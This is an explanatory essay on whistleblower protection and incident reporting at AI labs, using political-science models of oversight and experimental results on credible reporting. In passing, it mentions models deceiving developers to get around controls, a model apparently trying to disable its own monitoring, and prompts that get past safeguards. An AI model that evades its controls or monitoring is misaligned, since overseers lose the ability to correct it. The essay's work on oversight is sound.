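# Whistleblowing and incident reporting at AI labs: what makes a report credible and cheap to file

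## Fire alarms, and who can raise one about an AI lab

A whistleblower discloses danger or wrongdoing they learned about through their work. Incident reporting means filing accounts of events that caused harm or nearly did, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have relied on both kinds of report for decades. Lawmakers are now extending them to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws that require some incident reports.

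Regulators need reports because they can see only part of what happens inside an AI lab. A training run, the computation that produces a new model, takes weeks or months in data centres that outsiders do not enter. The company then tests the model and often uses it internally before anyone else has access. To find every problem itself, a regulator would need inspectors who were present throughout and knew about as much as the engineers. No regulator has such inspectors, so regulators depend on other people to tell them when something is wrong. Those people may have a great deal to lose by speaking, or very little, and they may be mistaken or lying.

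### Police patrols and fire alarms

The terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" come from research on the US Congress. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) answered the complaint that Congress made little effort to monitor the federal agencies it had created by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In a police patrol, the authority inspects or audits whether or not anyone has complained. With a fire alarm, it investigates after a third party reports a problem. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) restates the argument this way: a Congress that rarely patrols may still control its agencies, because interest groups and constituents will report an agency's misbehaviour, and the prospect of being reported deters some of it.

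A legislator has several reasons to prefer alarms to routine monitoring. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, compare three ways she can get information about an agency. She can monitor it directly, but this takes time and defeats one purpose of handing the work to specialists. She can ask the agency, which has the information but may not want to share it. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who does the work of finding out but also gets a chance to mislead her. Alarms also suit her electoral interests, because routine monitoring wins few votes while an alarm brings headlines, as Kamarck (2016) points out in *Congressional Oversight*. Staffing limits monitoring too. By Kamarck's count, 7,203 people worked in the offices of members of Congress, while the executive branch had about 2.7 million civilians and nearly 1.5 million military personnel.

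All of these reduce the legislator's burden. A fire alarm system shifts the work of finding problems to whoever raises the alarm, who also bears the consequences of raising it. Congress can take back some of that burden, and Bawn notes that it does so selectively, by making agencies easier to access for the groups it wants to help.

Kamarck wants more patrols, which find problems before they become serious. Fire-alarm oversight, she says, starts only after something has gone badly wrong. This objection is stronger for AI, because some of the harms people fear could not be reversed. An alarm can help prevent those harms only if somebody raises it when they see a warning sign.

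There is some evidence that alarms reveal problems that patrols miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from two groups that campaign on AI risk, cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. These figures can only cover fraud that somebody detected, and fraud is familiar and already illegal. The fire-alarm idea was first applied to congressional oversight of the bureaucracy, but Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, writes that even there evidence is limited on who pulls the alarms and which ones get Congress to act.

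The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same phrase differently in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In the essay, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger.

### Five kinds of report

An insider's disclosure comes from a current or former employee, contractor or adviser of the lab. It may go to a manager, the board, a regulator, a state attorney general, a legislator or a journalist. Insiders can know things nobody else does, such as an alarming test result and what management said about it. Ganz and Koch argue that employees are much better placed than any regulator to spot risks, because AI changes so quickly and so few people outside the companies understand it. But an individual insider may see only one part of the company and not know that another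 team has already dealt with the problem.

The second kind is a confidential near-miss report, which describes an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The filer is usually the person who saw or caused the event, and is often the only one who knows how it came about. The natural recipient is a body that collects such reports to learn from them and keeps the filer's name secret. Because it knows the name, it can go back with questions more easily than if the report were anonymous. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), mature high-risk industries include near misses in their systems for detecting trouble, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent, so for AI labs this kind of report is still mostly a proposal.

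In mandatory incident reporting, the company itself reports to an office named in the law. In California, for example, a frontier developer (a company training the most capable models, as the law defines them) reports a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company holds the logs and can question its own staff, so in principle it knows more than any other filer, but it also has the most reason to say little. What it must report depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the EU's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's also covers one kind of event before any harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

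Users, victims, competitors, campaign groups and other outside parties can complain to a regulator, to the company, or to a public database such as the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone. They typically know the effect but have to guess at the cause. Someone refused a loan by an automated system, for example, knows nothing about the model behind the decision. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identifies intellectual property law as a major barrier here, because it often hides the crucial information. But outside parties may see effects that the company cannot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that when a harm is spread thinly over many people, detection may depend entirely on those affected.

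Finally, a researcher may report a flaw in a model, such as a prompt that reliably gets past its safeguards. The report usually goes to the company that made the model, and sometimes also to other companies whose models may share the flaw. The researcher knows precisely how to trigger the flaw, but not why it exists or whether anyone has exploited it. This is generally the easiest kind of report to check, since the recipient can repeat the steps, while an insider's account of a conversation in a meeting is among the hardest. Ease of checking matters a lot. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, conclude from a model of elections that a challenger's alarm about an incumbent can inform voters well, provided they can verify it with almost no effort or expense. Otherwise, the incumbent can dismiss it as fake.

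### The legal terms

A *protected disclosure* is a report that the law forbids anyone to punish a person for making. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that existing protections tend to apply only if the report concerns a subject the law covers and the reporter followed the established procedure. A true and important report can fail either condition. For example, an engineer who goes to a newspaper when the statute names an agency may have no protection. Katyal counts more than fifty US federal statutes with whistleblower provisions beyond the 1989 act for government employees, each with its own subject matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects employees who reveal corporate fraud to the appropriate authority. Public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes because private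 companies build most of the large models.

*Retaliation* is harm inflicted on someone because they reported. Dismissal is the obvious form, but Ganz and Koch also count punitive transfers, harassment, reduced hours or duties, withheld promotion or training, and threats of any of these. Suing someone for reporting, or taking away their shares, can also be retaliation.

The *reasonable belief* standard protects a reporter who turns out to be wrong if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. For example, an engineer might read a test log as showing that a model tried to switch off its own monitoring, report it, and later learn that the cause was a bug in the test. The engineer is still protected if a competent colleague would have read the log the same way. A person who files a report they know to be untrue does not meet the standard.

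*Standing* is the legal right to sue, or to file a complaint that the receiving body must consider. A letter from someone without standing can be ignored. The right may depend on who is complaining and about whom. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes separate routes under the EU's AI Act. Citizens can complain to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. "Downstream providers", the companies that build their own products on a general-purpose model, can complain to the EU's AI Office about the model's maker. A panel of scientific experts can issue alerts about EU-wide risks, and whistleblowers have their own protected route.

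A *non-disclosure agreement* is a contract in which someone promises to keep certain information secret. Companies have ordinary reasons to use them, such as keeping a lab's methods from its rivals. They become a problem when they also cover safety concerns, or when a company threatens a financial penalty for speaking, as OpenAI did with exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk. Ganz and Koch recommend that whistleblower rights override any such contract. They would also bar companies from requiring whistleblowers to go through private arbitration before they can go to court.

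### What a report costs

For an insider, the biggest risk of reporting is usually losing their job. In Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in more than 40% of the cases. The 40% figure probably understates how often fear deters people, because case studies of whistleblowers leave out anyone who was too afraid to report.

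Besides losing the job, the reporter may forfeit equity and may need a lawyer before filing as well as after. A legal claim takes time, and a reputation as a troublemaker can outlast it. Someone whose visa depends on the employer may have to leave the country, which makes it hard to pursue a claim there. Ganz and Koch say that non-citizens make up a large part of the AI workforce, though they give no figure. They also say that the main deterrent is the expectation that nobody will act on the report. They offer no data for that ranking, but a person who expects nothing to change does have little reason to accept even a small risk.

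Outside parties mostly have less to lose. A campaign group may risk some credibility, and a researcher gives up time and might face a legal threat for probing the model. A company that reports its own incident invites investigation and bad publicity.

Every report also makes work for the receiver, who has to read it, judge whether it is serious and then check it. Checking a claim about a frontier model takes technical staff whom few agencies employ. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same burden inside companies, where automated monitors raise so many alerts that sorting them takes considerable work. Past a certain volume, weak reports also make the receiver less likely to act on good ones. Cameron and Gordon describe an analysis of American appeal courts, in which a judge's dissent serves as an alarm to the Supreme Court. If the judge's views are too extreme, the dissents come too often and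 the Supreme Court starts to ignore them.

Oversight that relies on alarms can fail in two ways. In a missed alarm, the danger is real but nobody reports it, or the receiver disregards the report. In a false alarm, someone reports a danger that doesn't exist, either by honest mistake or by lying. Measures against one error tend to make the other worse.

Suppose that in one year a hundred people at AI labs come to believe that something dangerous is happening, each about a different matter, and that five of them are right. If filing is difficult or risky enough to deter four in five of them, whether or not they are right, the authority gets twenty reports. On average, one of those is true, and the authority misses the other four dangers. If filing is easy and safe and everybody files, the authority hears about all five dangers but has to check a hundred reports to find them. The share of true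 reports is one in twenty either way. Difficulty or risk makes reports more believable only if it deters people who are mistaken or lying more than it deters people who are right.

### What is peculiar to AI labs

Much of the above would also apply to a bank or a chemical plant. One difference at AI labs is how few people have the relevant knowledge. Perhaps a dozen employees have seen a given test result. If none of them speaks, there may be no other source, and if one does, anonymity offers little protection because the company has so few people to check. Many of these employees are safety researchers and testers whose job is to raise concerns, and Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning what employees say as part of their work. An employer can argue that a researcher who warned about a model was only doing the job and made no protected disclosure.

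Pay is the next difference. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar equity. While a company has no stock market listing, employees can usually sell only when and to whom it allows, so they depend on its goodwill even to sell equity they have fully earned. A listing reduces the company's control over shares they already own, but they would still normally lose unearned grants on dismissal. Existing whistleblower statutes do not mention equity explicitly. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a wronged employee recover it, but someone deciding whether to file can't count on that.

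Finally, many of the feared harms break no existing law. Whistleblower statutes often protect reports of legal violations, but a lab that trains a model its own staff consider dangerous may not be breaking any law. Some protections are broader, such as the federal rule for government contractors, which covers "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government-led project to build very advanced AI could operate safely, calls this approach promising. But it notes that experts disagree widely about the size and timing of AI risks, so an employee could struggle to prove that a danger is substantial, let alone specific. It points to a proposal that would also protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would protect an engineer who has a worrying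 test result but can't point to a broken law, though the agency would also have to check many false alarms.

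## When a report can be believed: the theory

An alarm helps a regulator only if she can learn something from it. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) tried to derive the conditions under which a person who knows little can learn from someone who knows more and may be lying. They objected that research on legislatures had simply assumed an answer to whether legislators could learn from oversight. Some scholars assumed that agencies would use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others saw how much oversight legislators carried out and assumed that it worked.

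*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* uses a version of the model in which an agency has proposed to replace an existing policy, and a legislator does not know whether the change would be good for her. An informant who does know tells her that it would make her better or worse off. A third party then reveals the truth with a probability that everyone knows in advance. The legislator can also pay to find out for herself, and then she accepts or rejects the proposal. For AI, the legislator could be a regulator, the proposal a lab's plan to release a model, and the informant an engineer who has seen the test results.

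An informant can always lie, so the legislator he informs needs to know whether he has a motive. Lupia and McCubbins found four conditions that help her: she sees somebody informed give something up in order to act, lying carries a penalty, the informant wants the same outcome as she does, or there is a chance that someone will verify what he tells her. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but she learns nothing if all four are absent.

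### Costly action

*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) gives the example of an agency that has to spend $100 to make a proposal. A legislator who sees the proposal can infer that the agency values the change at $100 or more, which rules out trivial changes. The agency bears the cost here, not the informant, but the same inference applies to a whistleblower. If an engineer gives up $200,000 in shares to go to a regulator, being heard must be worth at least that much to them.

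The regulator still doesn't know why reporting is worth so much to the engineer. The engineer may fear a catastrophe, but a grudge or a rival's job offer could also make reporting worth $200,000. Lupia and McCubbins compare their reasoning to Michael Spence's account of hiring, in which a qualification helps employers identify skilled applicants because it is harder for unskilled people to obtain. Retaliation need not separate truthful engineers from lying ones in this way, because a company can dismiss either just as easily and may have more reason to dismiss the truthful one.

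### A penalty for lying

*Who Controls?* also gives an example of a penalty for lying. The informant receives $11 if the legislator rejects the proposal. If she accepts it, he receives $19 when the proposal is X and $24 when it is Y. He knows which it is, but she does not. Any lie costs him $10. Suppose he is considering calling a proposal "better" for her when it is worse.

| Proposal | If she accepts | If she rejects | Gain from a successful lie | Gain after the $10 penalty |
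|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $19 | $11 | $8 | –$2 |
| Y | $24 | $11 | $13 | $3 |

The penalty deters the informant from lying about X but not about Y. So if X would be bad for her and he says "better", she can conclude that the proposal is Y. This doesn't show that he is honest, because he would call Y "better" whether or not it was. (The calculation assumes that he expects her to act on what he tells her.) Similarly, a modest penalty might deter an employee with a minor grievance from inventing a danger, but not an investor who has bet heavily on the lab's shares falling.

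The effect of a penalty also depends on the chance that someone catches the lie. Lupia and McCubbins multiply the size of the penalty by that chance, so a $10 penalty with a 50% chance of exposure is an expected penalty of $5. They add that an authority must be willing to punish the liars it catches, and that catching them is likely to be the hardest part.

The timing of the check also matters. If the check comes after the legislator has accepted the proposal, the informant keeps his gain even if he is exposed. With their numbers, a $10 penalty then deters the $8 lie only if exposure is more than 80% likely, and it doesn't deter the $13 lie even if exposure is certain. If the check comes before she decides, an exposed informant also loses the gain, so a 45% chance of exposure is enough to deter the $8 lie and a 57% chance is enough to deter the $13 lie. A regulator who can check quickly can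 therefore use a smaller penalty.

The penalty can be a loss of access instead of a fine. Lobbyists in Washington, for example, risk losing access to members of Congress if they are caught giving false information. That threat works on people who expect to report again, such as campaign groups and firms that test AI models. It works less well on an engineer who will probably file only one report in their career, although they may also care about their reputation among colleagues.

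### Shared interests and verification

If the legislator is certain that the informant wants the same outcome as she does, she can treat his statement as true. If she is certain that he wants the opposite, she should ignore it, even though it may be true. Most cases lie in between, and she gives his statement more weight the more likely it is that they want the same outcome.

Bawn doubts that the interests of legislators and the groups that raise alarms about an agency will often agree. These groups gain or lose from the agency's decisions, and they usually hold more extreme views than legislators, who answer to varied constituents and have to compromise with one another. But the groups' views are rarely secret. Congress knows roughly what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association each want from air quality rules. A regulator would also know what to expect from a group that campaigns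 to stop AI development, and could give more weight to a report from that group that a lab had behaved well.

Verification requires a second person who knows the facts and has a reason to tell the truth about them. Lupia and McCubbins suggest using opponents, because an informant has less to gain by lying when a well-informed adversary is ready to expose him. They argue that members of the US Congress are well placed to do this because they can draw on two chambers, rival committees and a separately elected president, while ordinary members of the British Parliament have few such sources. AI labs are closer to the British case. Rival companies understand the technology and might want to expose a competitor, but they haven't seen its internal test results. The colleagues who have seen those results all have the same employer as the informant.

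### Where the cost should fall

A sacrifice by the reporter and a penalty for lying can both make a report more believable, but they affect the number of true reports differently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people at AI labs come across 1,000 situations that might be dangerous, and 50 of them (5%) are.

If filing is free, suppose people report 80% of the real hazards and 20% of the situations that are harmless. The regulator receives 40 true alarms and 190 false ones, so an alarm is right about 17% of the time. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

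P(hazard | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose companies retaliate against anyone who files. People report only 20% of real hazards and 1% of harmless situations, so about 51% of reports now describe real hazards. In a third arrangement, filing is easy and safe, and the regulator checks reports and punishes people who lied. People again report 80% of real hazards, but only 4% of harmless situations.

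| | Free filing | Retaliation | Cheap filing, punished lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 190 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Share of real hazards missed | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a hazard when nobody reports | 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% |

A report's credibility depends on how much more likely people are to report a real hazard than a harmless situation. They are 20 times as likely both under retaliation (20% against 1%) and when lies are punished (80% against 4%), so a report is equally believable in either case. With free filing they are only four times as likely. Under retaliation the regulator never hears about 80% of hazards, compared with 20% when lies are punished. Silence is therefore less reassuring under retaliation. If nobody reports, the chance of a hazard falls only from 5% to about 4%.

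The example assumes that fear of retaliation deters people who are wrong much more than people who are right, which makes retaliation look better. If fear deterred three quarters of both groups, only 17% of alarms would be correct, the same as before.

Reporting systems should penalize lying but make filing easy. Legislatures can adjust the two separately, making it easier to file without reducing the penalties for lying. Lupia and McCubbins count the difficulty of obtaining standing among the burdens of raising an alarm, since someone who wants to challenge an agency in a US federal court generally has to show damage to their own interests. Congress has eased that burden in some environmental statutes by letting people sue over harm to the environment in general, and some agencies have set up offices to help complainants pay for their cases.

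When filing carries little risk, the regulator does have more reports to check, 78 in the example against about 20 under retaliation. The 4% is only an assumption about how people respond to penalties, which laboratory experiments can test.

### Honest mistakes

Lupia and McCubbins assume that any untrue statement is a lie. This is harmless in their model because the informant knows the facts. But an engineer at an AI lab may have only an odd test result and a suspicion, and so could be wrong without lying.

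Suppose the engineer thinks it 60% likely that the danger is real, and the law imposes a $50,000 fine on anyone whose report turns out to be wrong. If the engineer tells the regulator what they believe, they face a 40% chance of the fine, an average cost of $20,000. An engineer who is 95% sure faces an average cost of $2,500. So the fine encourages people to wait until they are nearly certain, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

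In the example of the 1,000 situations, suppose such a fine deters three quarters of the people who would otherwise have filed, whether they are right or wrong. People then report 20% of the real hazards and 1% of the harmless situations. These figures are the same as those for retaliation, so the gain from punishing lies is lost.

The reasonable belief standard avoids this by judging reporters on what they knew when they filed. It lets some liars escape, because a liar can claim to have made a mistake and the authority has to prove otherwise. Suppose this leniency doubled the false reports, from 4% to 8% of harmless situations. About 34% of alarms would then be correct, down from 51%, but the regulator would still miss only 20% of the hazards. That looks like a good trade where a missed hazard could be catastrophic and a false alarm takes a few weeks of an inspector's time.

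### Complainants who keep quiet

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that self-interested reporters' complaints can mislead even if every one is true, a problem separate from the lying discussed so far. The model concerns officials who grant or refuse something people want, such as an immigration permit or a medical procedure. The applicant knows whether he qualifies. The official has to judge from imperfect evidence, and faces a penalty if her superior investigates and finds that she was wrong.

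Applicants complain when they are wrongly refused a permit but not when they are wrongly granted one, so the superior hears about only one kind of error. The official notices that approving applications keeps her out of trouble, and if she fears investigation enough, she will start to approve people who don't qualify. To keep her willing to refuse, the superior has to ignore some justified complaints and look harder at cases nobody has complained about.

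A regulator with the power to approve AI models would have the same difficulty. A company would protest if the regulator wrongly blocked its model, but not if it wrongly approved a dangerous one, and the people at risk might not know about that mistake until something went wrong. An earlier paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), argues that feedback improves decisions when the people giving it want what the authority wants, and can make decisions worse when they don't.

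Prendergast also considers how burdensome complaining should be. The superior learns nothing if complaining is so burdensome that nobody does it, or so easy compared with the possible benefit that everyone who is refused does it. In the model, however, the slightest burden is enough to make complaints informative, because Prendergast assumes investigations never make mistakes. An applicant who doesn't qualify knows he can't win, so even filling in a form is not worth his while. This supports making reports easy to file, but only to the extent that the receiver can check them accurately. If investigators sometimes get it wrong, an unjustified complaint has a chance of succeeding and may be worth filing.

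The Los Angeles police are a real case of officials doing less to avoid complaints. According to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, from 1998 the department raised the penalties for misconduct, made complaints easier to file and investigated all of them, up from between 50% and 70%. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Officers began to "drive and wave", passing through neighbourhoods without getting out to confront suspects. A later study, *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests relative to crime fell by 40% and recovered after the department relaxed its oversight in late 2002. The Los Angeles sheriff's department saw no such change. The study makes a good case that oversight caused the retreat. But because the department also raised penalties and began investigating every complaint, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from easier filing.

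### True alarms that come too often

*Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, more directly challenges the idea of making reports easy to file. In its model, a lower court decides a case, perhaps against the wishes of a higher court. A potential whistleblower, such as a judge on the panel who disagrees, can dissent publicly, though doing so is a burden to her. The higher court sees the dissent but learns the facts only if it reviews the case, which takes time it could spend on other cases. The whistleblower never files a dissent that the higher court would reject on review, because it would gain her nothing. All the dissents she files are therefore true alarms, but they can still lose their effect.

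A dissent reveals that something is wrong, but not exactly how wrong. Suppose violations are spread evenly on a severity scale from 0 to 10, and a higher court finds a review worthwhile only if it expects a severity above 7. If the whistleblower reports violations between 6 and 10, the average is 8 and the court reviews them. If she reports everything between 2 and 10, the average drops to 6 and the court stops reviewing even the serious violations, although the additional reports are accurate.

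The lower court can foresee this, so when alarms become too frequent, it has less reason to fear a review and complies less. Beim and colleagues find that an intermediate willingness to blow the whistle produces the most compliance (they note the resemblance to Takáts's model of banks that report suspicious transactions). At that level, the threat of an alarm is enough, and the whistleblower never has to raise one. A regulator who receives few alarms therefore can't tell from that alone whether labs are behaving well or their staff are afraid to report.

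In the model, even a whistleblower who has exactly the same preferences and bears the same burdens as the higher court will report too often. She considers whether the current case deserves review, but not that each minor report makes the next serious one less credible. The model also implies that a whistleblower who loses little by dissenting has less influence, because the court knows it takes little to make her dissent.

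Some evidence from American courts fits the theory. Beim (2015), in *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely*, reports that a dissent is more likely to lead to a rehearing by the full appeals court if the dissenting judge is an ideological ally of the majority. An ally is less inclined to disagree with the majority, so her dissent suggests a more serious error. For the same reason, a warning from a researcher who has defended a lab for years might carry more weight than one from its regular critics.

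This qualifies the case for making reports easy to file but doesn't overturn it. The higher court in the model sees only whether there was a dissent. A regulator could ask for more, such as the test result, the date and the reporter's own estimate of its seriousness, and have someone spend an hour on each report before deciding which need a full investigation. Minor reports would then do less damage to serious ones. But the regulator needs staff to make that first judgement, and making filing easy without hiring them would invite the trouble that Beim and colleagues describe.

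### Reports under threat

The models so far treat any retaliation as a fixed penalty, but a company can choose whom to threaten, and when. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an authority that relies on messages it cannot verify from a potential whistleblower to decide when to intervene against someone who may be misbehaving. That person can credibly threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes.

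If the authority intervenes whenever it receives a report and never otherwise, each intervention exposes the whistleblower. A company can tell the one engineer who knows about a problem, "If an inspector comes, we will know it was you." If the engineer believes this, they stay silent, no inspector comes, and the company never has to carry out the threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that an authority that is too responsive to information shuts down communication.

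The authority can make its inspections reveal less about who reported. Suppose there are 100 AI projects, each with one engineer who would know of a problem, and ten of those engineers file reports. (These numbers are also invented.) If the authority inspects only those ten projects, every inspection exposes a reporter. Suppose instead that it inspects 60% of the projects with a report and 20% of the others. It then makes six inspections prompted by reports and 18 others, so a company under inspection can be only 25% confident that its engineer filed. If the company carries out a threat to punish the engineer anyway, it will be wrong three times out of four, and will lose loyal staff and perhaps face lawsuits.

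Ignoring four reports in ten would be hard to defend if any of them might concern an irreversible harm. But the authority can give engineers the same protection while acting on every report. If it inspects all ten projects with a report and a third of the other 90, it makes 40 inspections, and an inspected company can again be only 25% confident that its engineer filed a report. The gap between how the authority treats projects with and without a report exposes the engineer. Routine inspections narrow that gap, so police patrols can protect the people who raise fire alarms. But patrols also bring back some of the expense that fire alarms avoid.

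An authority reluctant to act on one report could wait for a second person to come forward. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show how this can go wrong when the punishment for the accused is severe. An abuser who has harmed one person has a strong reason to leave others alone, because a second accusation could convict him. His victim wants to speak only if others will too, but can guess that they have nothing to report. Each person's decision then depends more on what they expect others to do and less on what happened to them, so the reports can become almost uninformative. One remedy is a lighter punishment for the accused.

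*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds a similar problem when an authority adds up accusations about different offences to decide whether someone is probably guilty of at least one. This is a reason not to combine weak reports about separate incidents at a lab and impose a huge penalty on the total. It applies less to a dozen engineers who all saw the same test result, because if one of them has something to report, the others do too.

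### Claims about the future

Most of these remedies depend on the receiver finding out whether a report was true. The receiver can do this if the report is about a forged signature or a leaking valve, but many of the most important reports about AI are about something that has not happened, which is harder to check.

Suppose an engineer warns that a new model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm within two years, and none occurs. That outcome had a 90% chance if the engineer was right and a 99% chance if the true risk was only 1%, so the regulator learns almost nothing about which estimate was better. A liar who invented the 10% would be just as safe from exposure as an honest expert who believed it. Because the expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of exposure, even an enormous fine would do little to deter lying.

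If the harm occurs, the regulator has some confirmation, but the report was meant to prevent it. She also can't easily get someone else to settle the question beforehand, because independent experts disagree about the size of the risk and may not have access to the model. Cameron and Gordon stress how much voters depend on fact-checkers they trust, and the regulator may have none. A lab could dismiss an employee's forecast as baseless and might sincerely believe that it is.

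But part of such a report usually concerns the past. The engineer may state that the company ran a particular test in March, that the model got around its controls in 12 of 200 attempts, and that a manager who had seen the result approved the release. An inspector could check each of these claims against logs and emails within days, if the company had kept them. A penalty for knowingly false claims could apply to this part of the report, while the regulator's own experts judged what the result implied about future danger, so the engineer could file a good report without being right about the future.

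Some warnings contain very little that a regulator could check. A senior researcher might believe that a lab's safety methods will fail on a much more capable model, but have no document or test result to show for it. The regulator would then have to judge the warning by what the researcher had sacrificed to speak up and whether the researcher's interests seemed to match the regulator's, both of which are weaker evidence than a log file.

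## Experiments on who reports and who lies

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide what the facts are, so they know, as regulators rarely do, which reports are lies and who kept quiet about something true.

### Penalties and checks

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, tested penalties and checks on 324 students. The students answered maths problems from a US university entrance exam, choosing between two possible answers for each. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. For each problem, two students saw the solution and told the others which answer to pick. One informant earned 50 cents for every listener who was right, and the other earned 50 cents for every listener who was wrong. The listeners knew how the informants were paid, but not which informant was which.

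With the usual 11 listeners, a liar could make up to $5.50 on a problem. In some sessions the researchers took $15, $5 or $1 from any informant who lied. In others they checked the statements, either always or half the time, and replaced any lie with the truth before the listeners saw it. Some of these checks also carried a penalty.

| Rule | Change in truthful statements | Change in correct answers |
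|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| Always checked, no penalty | +22* | +54 |
| Always checked, $1 penalty | +46 | +58 |
| Always checked, $2 penalty | all truthful | +60 |
| Half checked, no penalty | +5* | +23 |
| Half checked, $1 penalty | +41 | +46 |
| Half checked, $2 penalty | +35 | +40 |

The changes are in percentage points. The first column compares informants with others who faced no penalty or check, and the second compares listeners with students who worked alone. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

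The $1 penalty worked about as well as the $15 one, although a successful liar could make several times as much. One possible reason is that a lie only earns money if it misleads people, and some listeners could solve the problem themselves. The true effect of the $1 penalty on honesty could also plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 67 points, so the experiment doesn't show that penalty size is unimportant.

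Checking reports without punishing lies had little clear effect on what informants said. Listeners still did better because the researchers had corrected some of the lies. A regulator who checks reports but never punishes liars might make better decisions without receiving more honest reports.

Hearing the informants' reasons also helped listeners. In another version, the informants could argue with each other in writing. The hostile informant lied every time, yet listeners were 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students working alone. A regulator may therefore find an engineer's report useful even if she distrusts the engineer's motives, as long as the report explains how the engineer reached the conclusion and she can follow the explanation.

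A regulator can often check only part of a report. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, gave a sender two numbers from 1 to 9. The receiver wanted to accept only if the numbers added up to at least 11, while the sender always wanted acceptance. The sender could claim anything about both numbers, but the receiver could check only one. When senders chose which number to reveal, they typically revealed the higher one and exaggerated the other. Receivers did about equally well whether they or the senders chose the number to be checked.

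In theory, the receiver can do no better than to accept whenever at least one number is 7 or more, and this rule still gives the wrong answer for 15 of the 81 possible pairs. Similarly, a whistleblower's genuine log file supports the claims it covers, but the regulator shouldn't take it as proof of the whistleblower's other claims.

### Protection attracts true and false reports

Legal protection should encourage people who fear retaliation to report, but it might also attract false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) measured both effects with 648 participants at the University of Hamburg, using six versions of a game. In each round, an employer could break a rule to gain 50 points at a third person's expense. An employee who knew whether the employer had broken the rule could report to a prosecutor either way. The prosecutor saw only whether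 the employee had reported, but could pay to find out whether the employer had broken the rule. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

On average, half of the employees were less productive than the person who would replace them, and half were more productive. Employers wanted to dismiss the less productive half anyway, so protection gave those employees a reason to lie.

| | No protection | Protection for every report | Protection only if misconduct is proved |
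|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive staff who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive staff who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive staff who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive staff who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Share of reports investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

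Protecting everyone who filed a report led to more true reports, but false reports increased more. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate. As a result, 38% of misconduct went undetected, compared with 29% when nobody had protection, and employers broke the rule about as often as before.

The prosecutors' caution was partly sensible. They lost 20 points if they investigated an innocent employer and none if they left one alone. With a guilty employer, they lost 10 points if they investigated and 20 if they didn't. Investigating therefore made sense only when a report had at least a two-thirds chance of being true. Reports were true often enough without protection (71%), but not when every report brought protection (58%).

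This can't be the whole explanation, because when protection required proof of misconduct, reports were more reliable than with no protection, but prosecutors still investigated fewer of them. In a further version, which protected employees if the prosecutor investigated, whatever the result, only 54% of reports were true. Prosecutors investigated 79% of those as well. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), false claims weakened the incentive to investigate. The 2020 version concludes that false claims explain only part of the change and suggests that prosecutors may underrate reports from protected employees.

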